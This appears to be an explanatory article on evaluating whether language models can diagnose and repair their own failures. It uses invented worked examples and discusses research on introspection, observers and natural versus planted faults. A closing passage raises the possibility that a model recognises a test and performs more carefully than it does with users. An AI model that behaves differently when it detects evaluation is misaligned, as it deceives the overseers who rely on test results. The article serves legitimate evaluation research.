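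A repair rate is hard to interpret without comparisons. Some failures disappear in an unchanged rerun, so a tester needs to measure how often that happens. Changing almost anything may also help, and she can measure that effect by applying the remedy for a randomly chosen cause. She should also try a generic request, such as "Answer my exact question", because a diagnosis that works no better than this isn't worth asking for. Luan and colleagues made a comparison of this sort and found that correcting agents at a suspicious step repaired more failures than intervening at a random one.

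*InT* (Yang, 2026) illustrates why such comparisons matter. A model with 4 billion adjustable numbers looked for the first error in its own mathematical reasoning and proposed a one-step correction. Training the model on these corrections, and then with reinforcement learning, raised its accuracy on a set of olympiad-style problems by nearly 14%. This shows that a model's own corrections can be part of a successful training method, but not how much of the gain came from finding the right error, since the reinforcement learning also contributed.

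The benefit of a self-diagnosis can depend on who reads it. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models, which had to predict the effects of changes to the prompt. The explanations improved the predictions of weaker models but worsened those of stronger models, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A tester should therefore measure repairs made by the kinds of people or programs that will use the diagnoses.

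### A worked test with 200 cases

All numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 200 answers to questions about contracts. Of these, 160 are poor, with 40 due to each of the four causes (a truncated document, a buried question, trained caution and a trained habit of summarising), and the other 40 are sound. She complains about all 200 and asks the model what went wrong. A diagnosis counts only if the model gives it in at least four of five fresh conversations. An observer reads the same transcripts under the same rule.

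For Model A, the right remedy repairs three-quarters of the failures. Any other remedy repairs one in ten, the same as an unchanged rerun, which is what the tester does if the model names no stable cause. Model A names the right cause for 120 failures, so the number of repairs is

120 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.10 = 94

A random choice among the four causes would be right for about 40 failures:

40 × 0.75 + 120 × 0.10 = 42

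Model B is different in two ways. It recognises the effects of its training every time but only guesses at faults in the conversation, so it is right about all 80 trained faults and 20 of the other 80. Its trained caution and habit are also so strong that no rewording works better than an unchanged rerun. The number of repairs is

20 × 0.75 + 80 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.10 = 29

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
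|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 160 failures | 120 (75%) | 100 (62.5%) |
| Observer's accuracy on the same failures | 120 (75%) | 60 (37.5%) |
| Lead over the observer | 0 points | 25 points |
| False alarms on the 40 sound answers | 10 (25%) | 4 (10%) |
| Repairs using the model's diagnosis | 94 (59%) | 29 (18%) |
| Repairs using a random diagnosis | 42 (26%) | 29 (18%) |
| Repairs using the generic request | 48 (30%) | 32 (20%) |
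| Repairs from an unchanged rerun | 16 (10%) | 16 (10%) |

Model A shows no sign of privileged access, because the observer model could have made the same diagnoses just as well. Model A's diagnoses are still useful, since acting on them repairs nearly twice as many answers as the generic request does. The user wouldn't care that the observer could have told her the same thing, unless it was cheaper to run.

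Model B has information about itself that the observer lacks, yet its diagnoses help the user no more than random ones. They could still help the developer, who can retrain the model. Model B's lead over the observer doesn't prove that the model introspects, because the fine-tuning may have stored a fact about its caution, as in causal bypassing.

A test of this size gives only approximate figures. The margin of error on Model A's accuracy is about 7 percentage points either way, so the test could miss a small lead over the observer. With only 40 sound answers, the margin on its false alarm rate is about 13 points. The tester may want more sound answers, especially since a false alarm can lead the user to replace a good answer with a worse one.

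### The test suite proposed on the Alignment Forum

A proposal written at OpenAI in 2022 takes a broader view of what to test. Posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, it divides self-awareness into self-knowledge, introspection and *self-location*. A model has self-knowledge if it knows facts about a system with its own name, such as how developers trained that system, and a long exam could test for this. It has self-location if it also acts on those facts as facts about itself. For example, if it learns that the system should answer a certain prompt in an unusual way, it answers that way when given the prompt.

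In the proposed test of introspection, two similar models predict which questions each of them will answer correctly. In a hypothetical result, BigBot's predictions are 95% accurate for itself and 90% for OmegaStar, while OmegaStar's are 90% accurate for both. Like the two-way comparison by Binder and colleagues, this helps rule out that BigBot is simply the better predictor. In the 200-case test, the assistant and the observer could likewise diagnose each other's failures as well as their own.

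The proposal's imaginary systems show that a model can have some of the abilities without the others. The proposal does not include having a model explain a particular failure or measuring whether the explanation helps. HelperBot knows a lot about itself and acts on that knowledge but can't introspect, rather like Model A. OracleBot can predict what researchers would find inside its own network better than what they would find in other models, but it doesn't know that the network is its own. It might diagnose a fault correctly and never apply the diagnosis to its next answer. To test whether an assistant can correct itself, a tester should therefore let it choose and apply the remedy.

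### Natural failures and recognisable tests

Planted causes may be easier to detect than natural ones. The activation tools that didn't help Karvonen and colleagues had clearly helped in earlier studies, where researchers looked for habits planted by narrow fine-tuning. Such a habit often shows up as a concept active in the network but absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural failure is usually an ordinary feature of the prompt. Karvonen's team also cites work by Hase and Potts in which a training method gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions.

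Results can also depend on which layer of the model experimenters alter. Rubin and colleagues found that OLMo's accuracy at locating an altered sentence fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they made the alteration at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

Besides planting causes, a tester can use natural failures and establish their causes through reruns. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, Gemma explained a short function called randomNum(max, min), which returns numbers above "max". Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma misstated it in 1 of 30, so the misleading names were an important cause. In another example, a comic story turned into one of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". A tester would be unlikely to think of planting either cause. An automated investigation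 of this kind cost about $2.

Training on natural cases may also carry over better than training on planted ones. Both Qwen models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to predict the effects of such varied changes got much better at predicting the effect of a hint, which the training had not targeted. But they did only about as well as Opus did by reading the same transcripts.

Natural failures often have several causes, and choosing clear-cut cases hides this. For Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues started with 1,637 claims that described a definite mechanism, then dropped about a fifth because the effect was hard to reproduce or the change altered several things at once. They don't treat their own written explanations as the right answers, because many probably miss important causes. A tester could plant two causes in the same case and ask the assistant to predict what would happen if she removed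 either cause or both. She could give partial credit to an assistant that found only one.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and take more care over its diagnoses than it does with users. Two hundred similar complaints about contracts, some of which stop in the middle of a sentence, would be easy to recognise as a test. Cases from real conversations would be harder to spot, and the tester could check whether the assistant does equally well on both. Finding out whether recognising the test changed a particular answer would be harder, because there may be no clean way to remove that recognition and rerun the request. Anthropic uses activation tools to look for awareness of testing that a model doesn't mention. Since these tools didn't improve predictions where researchers could check the answer, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on them as only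 suggestive.
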